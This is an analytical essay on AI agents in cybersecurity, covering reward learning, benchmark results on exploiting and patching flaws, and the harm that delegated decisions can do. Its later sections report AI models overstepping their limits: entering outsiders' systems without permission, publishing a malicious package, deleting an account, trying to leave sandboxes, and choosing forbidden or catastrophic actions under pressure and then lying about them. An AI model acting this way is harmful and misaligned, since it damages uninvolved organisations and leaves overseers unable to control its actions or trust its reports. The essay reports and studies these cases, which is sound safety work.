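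The head of security may isolate the server because she wants to protect the records and chooses well. She may also want thieves to succeed and choose as badly as possible for that goal, or she may have no goal and act from habit. Each explanation fits everything she does, though most people would reject the last two as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because reversing both her goal and her way of choosing actions makes the description hardly any longer. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation by habit may be even shorter than the true one.

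The theorem need not be alarming, because agents can use assumptions when they learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. A developer can build similar assumptions into an agent, such as that security staff generally want to stop thefts and mean it when they call a decision a mistake.

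Their agent also already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it could match the head of security's decisions perfectly without knowing her goals. It needs to know her goals only to improve on her, because then it must tell her mistakes from her preferences. The result is a problem for anyone who expects an agent to outperform its teachers by watching them, but it doesn't show that an agent can't become as good as they are.

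#### Better sources than behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data reveal about a reward function. It assumes unlimited data, a simplified environment, and a learner with a correct model of how people produce the data. In its framework, ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when used. Most kinds of data are good enough for an agent that only needs to act optimally in the environment where it learned.

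Comparisons between pieces of behaviour can be especially informative. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and do so exactly as the formula for reward models assumes, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how large the differences are. Comparisons without mistakes reveal only the order. For example, the head of security may always rank a needless isolation above an ignored attack, but the agent can't learn from this whether the attack is two or three times as bad. It needs to know that to decide what to do when the chance of an attack is 30%.

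She could fill that gap by comparing gambles. If she has no preference between a certain needless isolation and a 40% chance of ignoring an attack, then ignoring an attack is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as bad for her as a needless isolation. The agent needs this ratio, and she can supply it without explaining how she recognises an attack.

Skalse and colleagues also found that rewards learned from many kinds of data, including expert behaviour, can be almost arbitrary for actions that have different consequences in a new environment. An agent trained on a copy of the hospital's network where isolating a server never interrupts treatment might have learned nothing reliable about interruptions. This result assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after an action. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that learning across sufficiently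 different environments guarantees transfer even if some ambiguity remains.

All these encouraging results assume the right model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is very complex. For example, the formula for reward models would treat a 60–40 split between the hospital's security and surgical staff as if one person were unsure about two nearly equal options.

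These theorems give little support to the strong structural claim that no model can learn certain evaluation functions from language. They concern behaviour and comparisons, and leave out explanations, corrections and everything else people can say about their goals. They do support the weak claim, because when several reward functions fit the data equally well but lead to different actions, a better learner can't choose between them without a further assumption or a different kind of evidence.

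### An agent that investigates

A defender of the capability view can object that the floor is calculated for fixed information, whereas a capable agent looks for more. It might find the contractor's name on an old invoice, call the company's night line, and check whether the receiving machine belongs to the company. A perfect investigator might therefore lose much less than the 14 per case that a perfect reader of the records loses.

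The objection is correct, and planning experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest how much difference it could make. They scored the loss in an agent's first plan from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan nobody could carry out. The best model's loss was 0.03 when it had all the facts but 0.60 when it had to get the missing ones from a simulated colleague. The colleague knew every missing fact, so an agent that asked good questions could have avoided most of that loss. Agents do not yet ask good questions reliably, but developers can improve this ability.

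A capable agent may also think of an action that nobody listed. Suppose it can greatly slow the copying, with a loss of 8 if the job is legitimate and 30 if it is an attack. The average loss is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 30 = 14.6, about half that of isolating the server without further evidence, and the agent gets more time to investigate.

The floor that matters in practice is therefore the lowest loss an agent can reach with the inquiries and actions open to it, counting any losses these cause themselves. Young similarly argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the ways someone has of collecting data. A better model can use the available methods better, but the hospital decides whether the agent may read staff email or slow down a server. Some inquiries will also fail however well the agent conducts them, for example because a thief has added a false entry to the calendar or the only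 person who knows about the migration is on a plane.

Investigating first helps less the longer it takes. Suppose a thief does 1 unit of damage for every minute the copying continues. With a 30% chance of an attack, each minute of investigation adds 0.3 units of expected damage. An investigation that settles the matter in 20 minutes adds 6 units, far less than the loss of 28 from isolating the server at once. A 90-minute investigation adds 27, so the agent gains almost nothing by investigating first.

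## What has been measured as models improved

Montenegro expects AI to improve faster at attack, where a program can usually check the result, than at defence, where it usually can't. Researchers have now tested agents on enough kinds of work to compare this prediction with results. Some studies cover several generations of models and can show how quickly a skill is improving. Others tested models at only one point in time, so they can show that a task was hard for those models but not whether it is getting easier.

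### Exploiting, finding and patching flaws

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of both attack and defence. It uses 117 serious flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Most of the flaws come from auditing competitions. In the exploit task, an agent has to steal a contract's money on a private test blockchain, and a program replays the agent's transactions to check whether the money moved. In the patch task, the agent edits the contract, and automatic tests check that the attack now fails and the contract still works. In the detection task, the agent writes a report on a whole project, and another model checks how many of the human auditors' findings it contains.

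Agents quickly got better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. GPT-5 scored 33.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later, scored 71.0%. Scores for patching and detecting flaws were lower. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% of the flaws it was given, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at detection, found 45.6%. OpenAI notes that an agent attacking a contract has an explicit goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, while an agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after finding one.

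A program checks the patches too, so a missing verifier can't explain the low patching score, even though the results seem to support Montenegro. The difficulty was mostly in finding the flaw. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching when it was told which mechanism was broken. The percentages also cover different sets of flaws. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the exploit and patch tasks use smaller selections than the detection task.

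An earlier test, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), had the opposite result. It gave agents 40 known flaws in real software to exploit or patch. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Defence is therefore not always harder for AI than attack. In both tests, agents patched flaws well when somebody had already found them.

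Detection has the weakest check of the three tasks. If an agent reports a flaw that isn't on the auditors' list, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw the auditors missed. The smart contract auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that the list wrongly includes at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit, so an agent that correctly ignored one of them would lose a point.

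#### Newer models on the same test

Peng and colleagues repeated the exploit and detection tasks in early March 2026 with more models. Their results include four pairs of older and newer models from the same company, each pair tested in the same harness.

| Older and newer model | Detection | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 30.8% → 47.5% | 36.1% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 26.7% → 29.2% | 29.2% → 61.1% |
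| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 16.7% → 35.0% | 45.8% → 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex (high effort) | 28.3% → 22.5% | 23.6% → 41.4% |

On average, the newer models scored about 15 points higher on exploiting and 8 points higher on detection. This fits Montenegro's prediction, but the evidence is weak because there are only four pairs of models, and on each task the newer model scored lower in one pair. Peng and colleagues also ran most configurations only once, and the scores depend heavily on the setup. Their best exploit score for GPT-5.3-Codex was 49.7%, over 20 points below OpenAI's.

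Another, harder test used 22 real thefts that were too recent for the models to have read about in training. The best agent detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a usable result. But when five agents tried to carry out the thefts themselves, with six hours for each, none made a profit in any of the 110 attempts. The task was hard even though a program could check the profit exactly.

Models can quickly become able to do hard tasks of this kind. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best score on Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition problems, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular also has private problems that models can't have seen in training. On the hardest of these, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes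 the jump to a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses.

Models' ability to exploit flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, also jumped. In tests by Anthropic, all the language models could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards taking control with them. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, gained full control with 21 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so with two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

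A low score on a new test may therefore not last. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can work out what a program does without its source code, as analysts must do with most malicious software. Experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, produced 262 disguised versions of them and set questions that a computer can mark. The best of five models, GPT-5.6-sol, answered every question correctly for only 31.5% of the versions. These results are from August 2026 alone, so they can't show how fast models are improving at the task.

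### Hacking without a target

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares directed with open-ended hacking. The two companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real break-ins. Behind each flaw they hid a flag, which is secret text that proves an agent got in. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine, six of them for less than a dollar per success.

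The companies then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it. The agents found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, because they jumped from site to site without following up promising leads. In both versions, finding a flag confirmed success, so the lack of a check can't explain the difference. The agents did worse because they had to decide for themselves where to look. The extra cost was small, since each flag still cost less than $10.

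Wiz Research and Irregular report that without flags, agents produced more false alarms and exaggerated the importance of minor findings. They give no figures.

They also tried an agent on a real incident, in which a customer's machine behaved as if someone had stolen its credentials. The agent received three web directories from an earlier search and spent an hour attacking them without success. An investigator who had watched it fail searched again with a longer list of names, and within about five minutes found a management page open to the internet and logged in with the default password.

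The human investigator found the page by searching 350,000 names, after a first search of about 60,000 had missed it. This shows the value of widening a search, but the comparison was uneven because the investigator searched more names and already knew what hadn't worked. A developer could instruct an agent to widen its search when it gets stuck. The models date from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular expect later ones to do better.

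### Two ways to count a successful patch

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that a patch can stop a program from crashing without removing the flaw that caused the crash, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. A dispute over one study from August 2026 shows how much this can matter.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well AI repairs flaws that need changes in several places. The three worked at 1Password, which makes a password manager. They chose six recent, serious flaws in well-known software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel, and asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for 6,480 patches. They varied the instructions and how much testing the models could do, and sometimes deliberately gave them wrong information. They excluded 400 attempts in which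 a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

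Trail of Bits, a security firm, published a critique in September. According to the summary of it in Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the exploit supplied with the task. The firm has a stake in the question because it works with OpenAI on AI-assisted patching, as its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes. But it also said that 86% was far too generous as a measure of full repairs.

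The two percentages measure different things. Trail of Bits counted how often one known attack stopped working, which anyone can check by running the attack. 1Password checked whether every known way of exploiting the flaw was closed and the program otherwise behaved as it should. No single test can establish that, so Mierczuk and colleagues had the two models grade the patches, including ones the models had written themselves, and had people review disagreements.

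One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed users' text to a component that could run commands hidden in it. Both models often responded by neutralising certain characters in the text. This might block the supplied exploit, but another input could still reach the unsafe component. A proper fix would replace that component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing the flaw had a weakness like this, so even its stricter count may overstate how many patches were proper fixes.

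The counts also cover different sets of patches, so subtracting 26% from 86% does not give the share of patches that only looked like repairs. Neither percentage shows how a careful engineer would do with the same models. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 31% of patches were clean fixes when the models had only correct guidance, and wrong guidance cut that share to 15%. Most patches were defective even when the models had correct information about the flaw and its fix, so missing facts about the flaw were not the main problem. The models may have lacked skill, a good way to test their patches, or knowledge of how the program was supposed to behave.

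flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* also objects that the study has no human baseline, and that in the two cases where the study examines a human repair, the first fix was defective too. Two cases are too few for a comparison, but the objection is fair, because 26% may be better or worse than engineers would manage on such flaws. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors in the study and earlier research that Mierczuk and colleagues failed to cite.

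Their low figure is still plausible for complicated flaws. Wheeler also reports results from PatchBench, a separate 2026 benchmark that tests whether a patch removes the flaw and leaves the program working. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Both studies measured models at a single point in time. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* compares models over time on simpler problems, and reports that their overall rate of finding and repairing flaws rose from about 50% in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% in September 2025. Models have therefore improved at patching, at least on the kind of code used in those experiments. Anthropic told 1Password that AI now produces patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended running code to check a patch instead of only reading it, with experts as the final reviewers.

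### Bug reports and alerts

Software maintainers have a similar problem with AI-written bug reports. Trail of Bits says that models produce a "firehose" of findings, and that overstretched maintainers must separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

Results from individual projects vary widely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* discusses curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in which Mythos found only one low-severity flaw. Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. The curl result may mean that the model missed flaws, or that people had already found most of them. Neither result shows how many of the model's reports were valid. To measure progress on that, a project would have to track the share of AI-written reports it confirmed from year to year.

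A benchmark can measure part of this more easily because its designers know the answers. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces one with 14,822 code samples, some with real flaws and others that look risky but are safe. A model that reports everything suspicious would do badly on the safe samples. But such samples leave out much of what a maintainer has to consider, such as whether anyone uses the program in a way that exposes the flaw.

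Sorting alerts and searching for hidden intruders are closer to the hospital's problem. Elastic, which sells security software, tests models on both by staging an intrusion on its own system. Each model works through 21 requests with the same tools and data. The requests come in three versions, from a clear instruction to a vague one such as "Is this a real threat or a false positive?" Graders assess each model's actions as well as its answers, without knowing which model they are marking. A model that calls a file malicious without looking it up scores at most 6 out of 10, even if it is right.

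The main finding is that the best model differs from task to task. A model that is good at working out where an intruder might be hiding can be mediocre at carrying out a response with several steps that must be done in order. This is a reason not to infer an agent's skill at one security job from its score on another.

When Elastic's requests are vague, the evidence still makes the correct answer clear. The malicious file carries a signature that antivirus programs are designed to recognise, and the intrusion is always real. A model that called every alert an attack would therefore get the main verdict right, but at the hospital it would shut down a server during every migration.

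In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can judge how an agent did its work, which often can't be checked automatically. They had an agent carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a network. Experts then divided good conduct into narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent stayed away from a forbidden machine and whether it tried several methods before giving up. The agent's records averaged 138 tool calls each.

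The best AI judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against the experts' answers. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models that were cheaper and weaker than the agent could still judge its work. The experts never disagreed on the same record, so the questions had agreed answers, even though no program could check them. The experiment measured models at only one point in time, and it doesn't show how a model would judge questions on which experts differ, such as whether the hospital's head of security was right to isolate the server.

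### Choosing defences on a budget

Security teams also have to decide which protections to buy. In *Structured but Fragile*, published in August, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on this decision. They drew seven maps of possible attacks, including a ransomware campaign and a theft of payment cards. Each map shows the steps an attacker could take and which protections would hinder each step. The models had to choose protections within a budget.

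Malacaria and Zhang define the risk of a plan s as the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining route:

R(s) = max over routes π of ∏ pₑ(s).

Here pₑ(s) is the chance that the attacker gets past step e when plan s is in place, and ∏ multiplies these chances along a route. Suppose a thief can reach the hospital's database with a stolen password or through an outdated server, and would always succeed by either route without protection. Two protections are available for each route, and each halves the thief's chance of success. If the hospital puts two protections on the password route, the thief's chance there falls to 25%, but the thief will use the server and succeed every time. One protection on each route reduces the thief's chance to 50%.

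An optimisation program found the best plan for each map and budget. The models' plans were close to the best one on the simpler maps but clearly worse on the larger maps. Part of the gap may be because the program had a number for each protection's effectiveness, whereas the models had only ratings such as "high" or "medium".

Models from the same four companies then graded the plans from 1 to 6 without knowing where they came from. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately poor plan, and later showed it to the models again under the name "optimal defender". They did this with three versions of the instructions.

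| What the models were asked for | Poor plan, no label | Poor plan labelled "optimal" | Best plan, no label | Cases in which the labelled poor plan beat the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal grades for reducing risk | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Verbal grades for general strengths and weaknesses | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Numerical scores for general strengths and weaknesses | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

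A misleading label raised the poor plan's score by about two points, and with the vaguest instructions the poor plan usually beat the best one. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to compare suppliers' products, since every supplier describes its product as excellent. A better model could avoid this failure of judgment, because the grader could read the plan itself and the label added no evidence. People can be swayed by labels too, and Malacaria and Zhang didn't test whether human experts would have done better.

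The models' grades also matched the calculated risk less well on larger maps. The correlation between low risk and high grades fell from 0.87 on the smallest map to 0.27 on the largest. Of the four models, Claude produced the plans closest to the best ones in calculated risk, but its plans got the lowest grades.

In one version of the payment-card case, every grader preferred a plan that used a well-known kind of encryption, although another plan covered the routes on the map better. This is an error under the formula. But specialists regard that encryption as strong protection in practice, so the graders may have known something that wasn't on the map. Malacaria and Zhang accept that their best plan is best only if the map and its numbers are right.

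They also asked the four companies' models, using newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, to write a program that solves the problem. Every program found the best plan whenever it finished, though some took too long on large maps. So the models could turn a clearly stated problem into an exact calculation, even though they didn't reliably judge plans by reading them. A hospital could give its agent an optimisation program if the hospital could estimate how well each protection works. Only one set of models graded the plans, so the study doesn't show whether newer models are less sensitive to labels.

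### Forecasting, freelance work and research

Other kinds of work have been measured more often over time. In forecasting, nobody can check an answer until the outcome is known. The website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been about 20 points a year earlier. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

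This is the best evidence here that models can learn to weigh uncertain evidence. Forecasters have to combine incomplete and conflicting reports, much as a security analyst does. But a developer can test a forecasting system on thousands of past questions with known answers, while the hospital has only a few confirmed thefts to test on. A thief may also make a theft look like a migration, whereas the events in Metaculus questions aren't altered to fool the forecaster.

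The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most such work has no automatic check, so agents can improve quickly without one at the time of the task. However, the agents get a written brief, and a failed project does far less harm than mistakenly shutting down a hospital server.

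Epoch AI, a research group, got a different result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though the best model did much of each task well. Staff graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, averaged 17 points higher.

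Some of the weaknesses were in judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a problem for an agent that has to check its own work. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The test covers one organisation at one point in time, and a score of zero is less informative than it seems, because a model could improve a great deal and still not meet the full standard on any task.

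### Missing checks, missing context or harder work

The table below shows the results that cover more than one generation of models. In some of them the harness also changed, so the gains are not due to the models alone.

| Task | How graders check the result | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking problems (Cybench) | Automatically | 10% (early 2024) | 82% (November 2025) |
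| Exploiting smart contracts (EVMbench) | Automatically | 33.3% (GPT-5) | 71.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Finding flaws in smart contracts (EVMbench) | Against a list of known flaws | 16.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 35.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Finding and repairing insecure code | Against known flaws | About 50% (October 2024) | 75–80% (September 2025) |
| Forecasting (Metaculus) | Against the outcome | 20 points behind professionals (spring 2025) | 0.26 points behind (summer 2026) |
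| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | By comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

These figures can't be used to rank the tasks by how quickly models improved, because the rises from 2.5% to 41.3% and from 50% to 80% start at different levels and the tests differ in difficulty. Tests also stop measuring progress when scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on many early benchmarks because both were close to full marks, while harder tests showed that Mythos was much better at developing exploits.

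The table counts against a simple rule that AI improves only where a program can check the result. Scores rose quickly on freelance projects and forecasts, although neither has an instant check. SRE-Bench and the 22 real thefts show that an automatic check doesn't guarantee a high score. Montenegro's argument may still be right about training, since developers can practise attacks more easily than defence, but the results don't isolate that effect.

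Missing context explains some of the low scores. On EVMbench, an agent's patching score rose to about 90% when it was told where the flaw was, so its earlier failures came mostly from not finding the flaw. Better models could reduce this problem by searching the code more effectively. On 1Password's more complicated flaws, correct guidance helped much less. Those repairs seem to have been harder to make, harder to verify, or both, and the study doesn't separate the two.

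The tests on alerts, defence plans and research each measured models at only one point in time, so we don't know whether models are slowly improving at them. Most also have an answer that the designers consider correct, so they reveal little about how models handle cases in which the evidence fits two explanations or the people in charge disagree about what matters. Forecasting is closest to the first kind of case, because a good forecaster can only say how likely an event is. But an accurate probability of theft would not be enough to decide whether to isolate the hospital's server.

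## From mistakes to danger

Skill tests measure how often an agent makes mistakes. A hospital also needs to know how much harm those mistakes will do, because the harm can rise even as the error rate falls.

### Fewer mistakes, more decisions

The expected harm from an agent over a year is

H = N × p × L,

where N is the number of decisions people leave to it, p is the share it gets wrong, and L is the average loss from a wrong decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, gets 5% of them wrong, and each error causes a loss of 10. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × 10 = 500. A better model then gets only 1% wrong, so the hospital lets it make 10,000 decisions. The expected harm is now 10,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 1,000. The agent is wrong a fifth as often but does twice as much harm, because it makes ten times as many decisions.

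A defender of the capability view can correctly object that the hospital chose to delegate more, though the task did not require it. Growth in delegation is therefore not evidence for the structural view. The example also leaves out how the other 9,000 decisions were handled before the better agent took over. If analysts made them, with a 5% error rate and the same loss per error, they caused 4,500 units of harm a year, and the total fell from 5,000 to 1,000 after the change. Wider delegation adds to the harm only if the agent does worse than whoever decided before, or takes risky actions that nobody used to take.

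The objection is less convincing as a forecast. Organisations delegate more partly because models have improved, and fast attackers leave people less time to decide. Few respondents in the SANS survey called their automated incident response fully autonomous, so N could grow a great deal. The error floor limits how far the average loss per decision, p × L, can fall, but nothing comparable limits how far N can grow. An agent's good record may also encourage a hospital to hand over decisions in which mistakes do more harm, which would raise L.

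The formula also leaves out how the harm is spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and one night a confusing software update gives each agent a 1% chance of wrongly isolating a server. If the agents err independently, about ten hospitals lose a server, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 do. If all the agents react identically, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 1,000 hospitals lose a server at once. The average is ten in both cases, but each error does more harm when they all happen together, because the hospitals cannot send patients to their neighbours. An attacker who learns how to fool one copy of the model can try the same method on the rest.

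### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner, fictional hacking exercises in which the model had to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The models therefore had to judge whether the systems they reached were real and whether they had permission to enter them.

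Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet early on and published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

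Anthropic re-ran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up that way of publishing the package only when told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

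An unreleased research model investigated more carefully. When its target machine shut down, it tested at length whether the internet it could see was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided it was inside a replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but its stopping was partly luck. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

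Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the test. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Four separate runs made the same mistake about the same company, so a vote among them would not have caught it.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command to end it did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to finish the task and entered an outsider's machine.

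Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have got online, or fewer than one run in 20,000. The rate among runs that did get online is probably higher, but the incidents show that a rare mistake can still do serious harm.

AI companies and testers reported other cases that summer. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that also involved the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty setup cannot explain every case.

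#### Cause and remedy

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

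Anthropic could not trace the bias to a single cause. It suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation because they do so much of their training in simulations, and that flawed training tasks may have taught them to cheat. It also says it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8. Anthropic is adding such exercises, removing flawed training tasks, and using monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly gets online.

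The error floor does not explain most of this harm, because the models had enough evidence to do better. That and the effect of training support the capability view. But Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models, and its judgment was not as good as its hacking.

Missing instructions also mattered. In re-runs of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model still acted against the real company's site 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate, but a notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence about which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented the incident. Mythos 5 needed more than one such sentence, because a reminder of the limits stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

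### Whether stronger models behave better

Anthropic also built two simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the model must complete a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. In the other, it must do ordinary software work that it cannot finish without trying to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

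| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Apart from Mythos 5, newer models mostly made fewer attempts to leave the sandbox. The hacking exercise shows no such trend, and there Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models took severely harmful actions only when their output correctly described the environment as fake.

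Comparisons across companies also don't clearly show whether better models are safer. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models, the newest from early 2025. In 4,800 of them, an agent directed a biology laboratory or a country at war and could choose a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike. A second model described the result of each action and made most results bad, so the agent made little progress by safe means. The agent could ask a supervisor for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the supervisor always refused. Most models still took it in some runs, at rates from 13% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. The other 9,600 simulations tested whether agents would lie about the catastrophic action afterwards, and many did.

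Among ordinary models, those with higher reasoning scores made the catastrophic choice less often, which fits the capability view. But four models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, made it unusually often despite their strong reasoning. Four models are too few to show that this kind of training caused the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes an agent safer.

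*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relation between general ability and safe conduct. In each of its 5,874 tasks, an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same job. The safe tool always returns an error, while increasingly senior staff send messages pressing the agent to finish. The 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks on average without pressure and 46.9% with it. In the security tasks, the rate under pressure ranged from 14.7% for OpenAI's o3 to 86.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation with a popular ranking of general ability was only about 0.10, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was positive or negative.

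An agent in PropensityBench can behave well only by leaving the job unfinished, so the 46.9% figure reflects how models behave when they are stuck and is weak evidence about ordinary work. Three of the four Claude models were similarly stuck before they attacked outsiders, because they had lost their target or failed to find the secret text on it.

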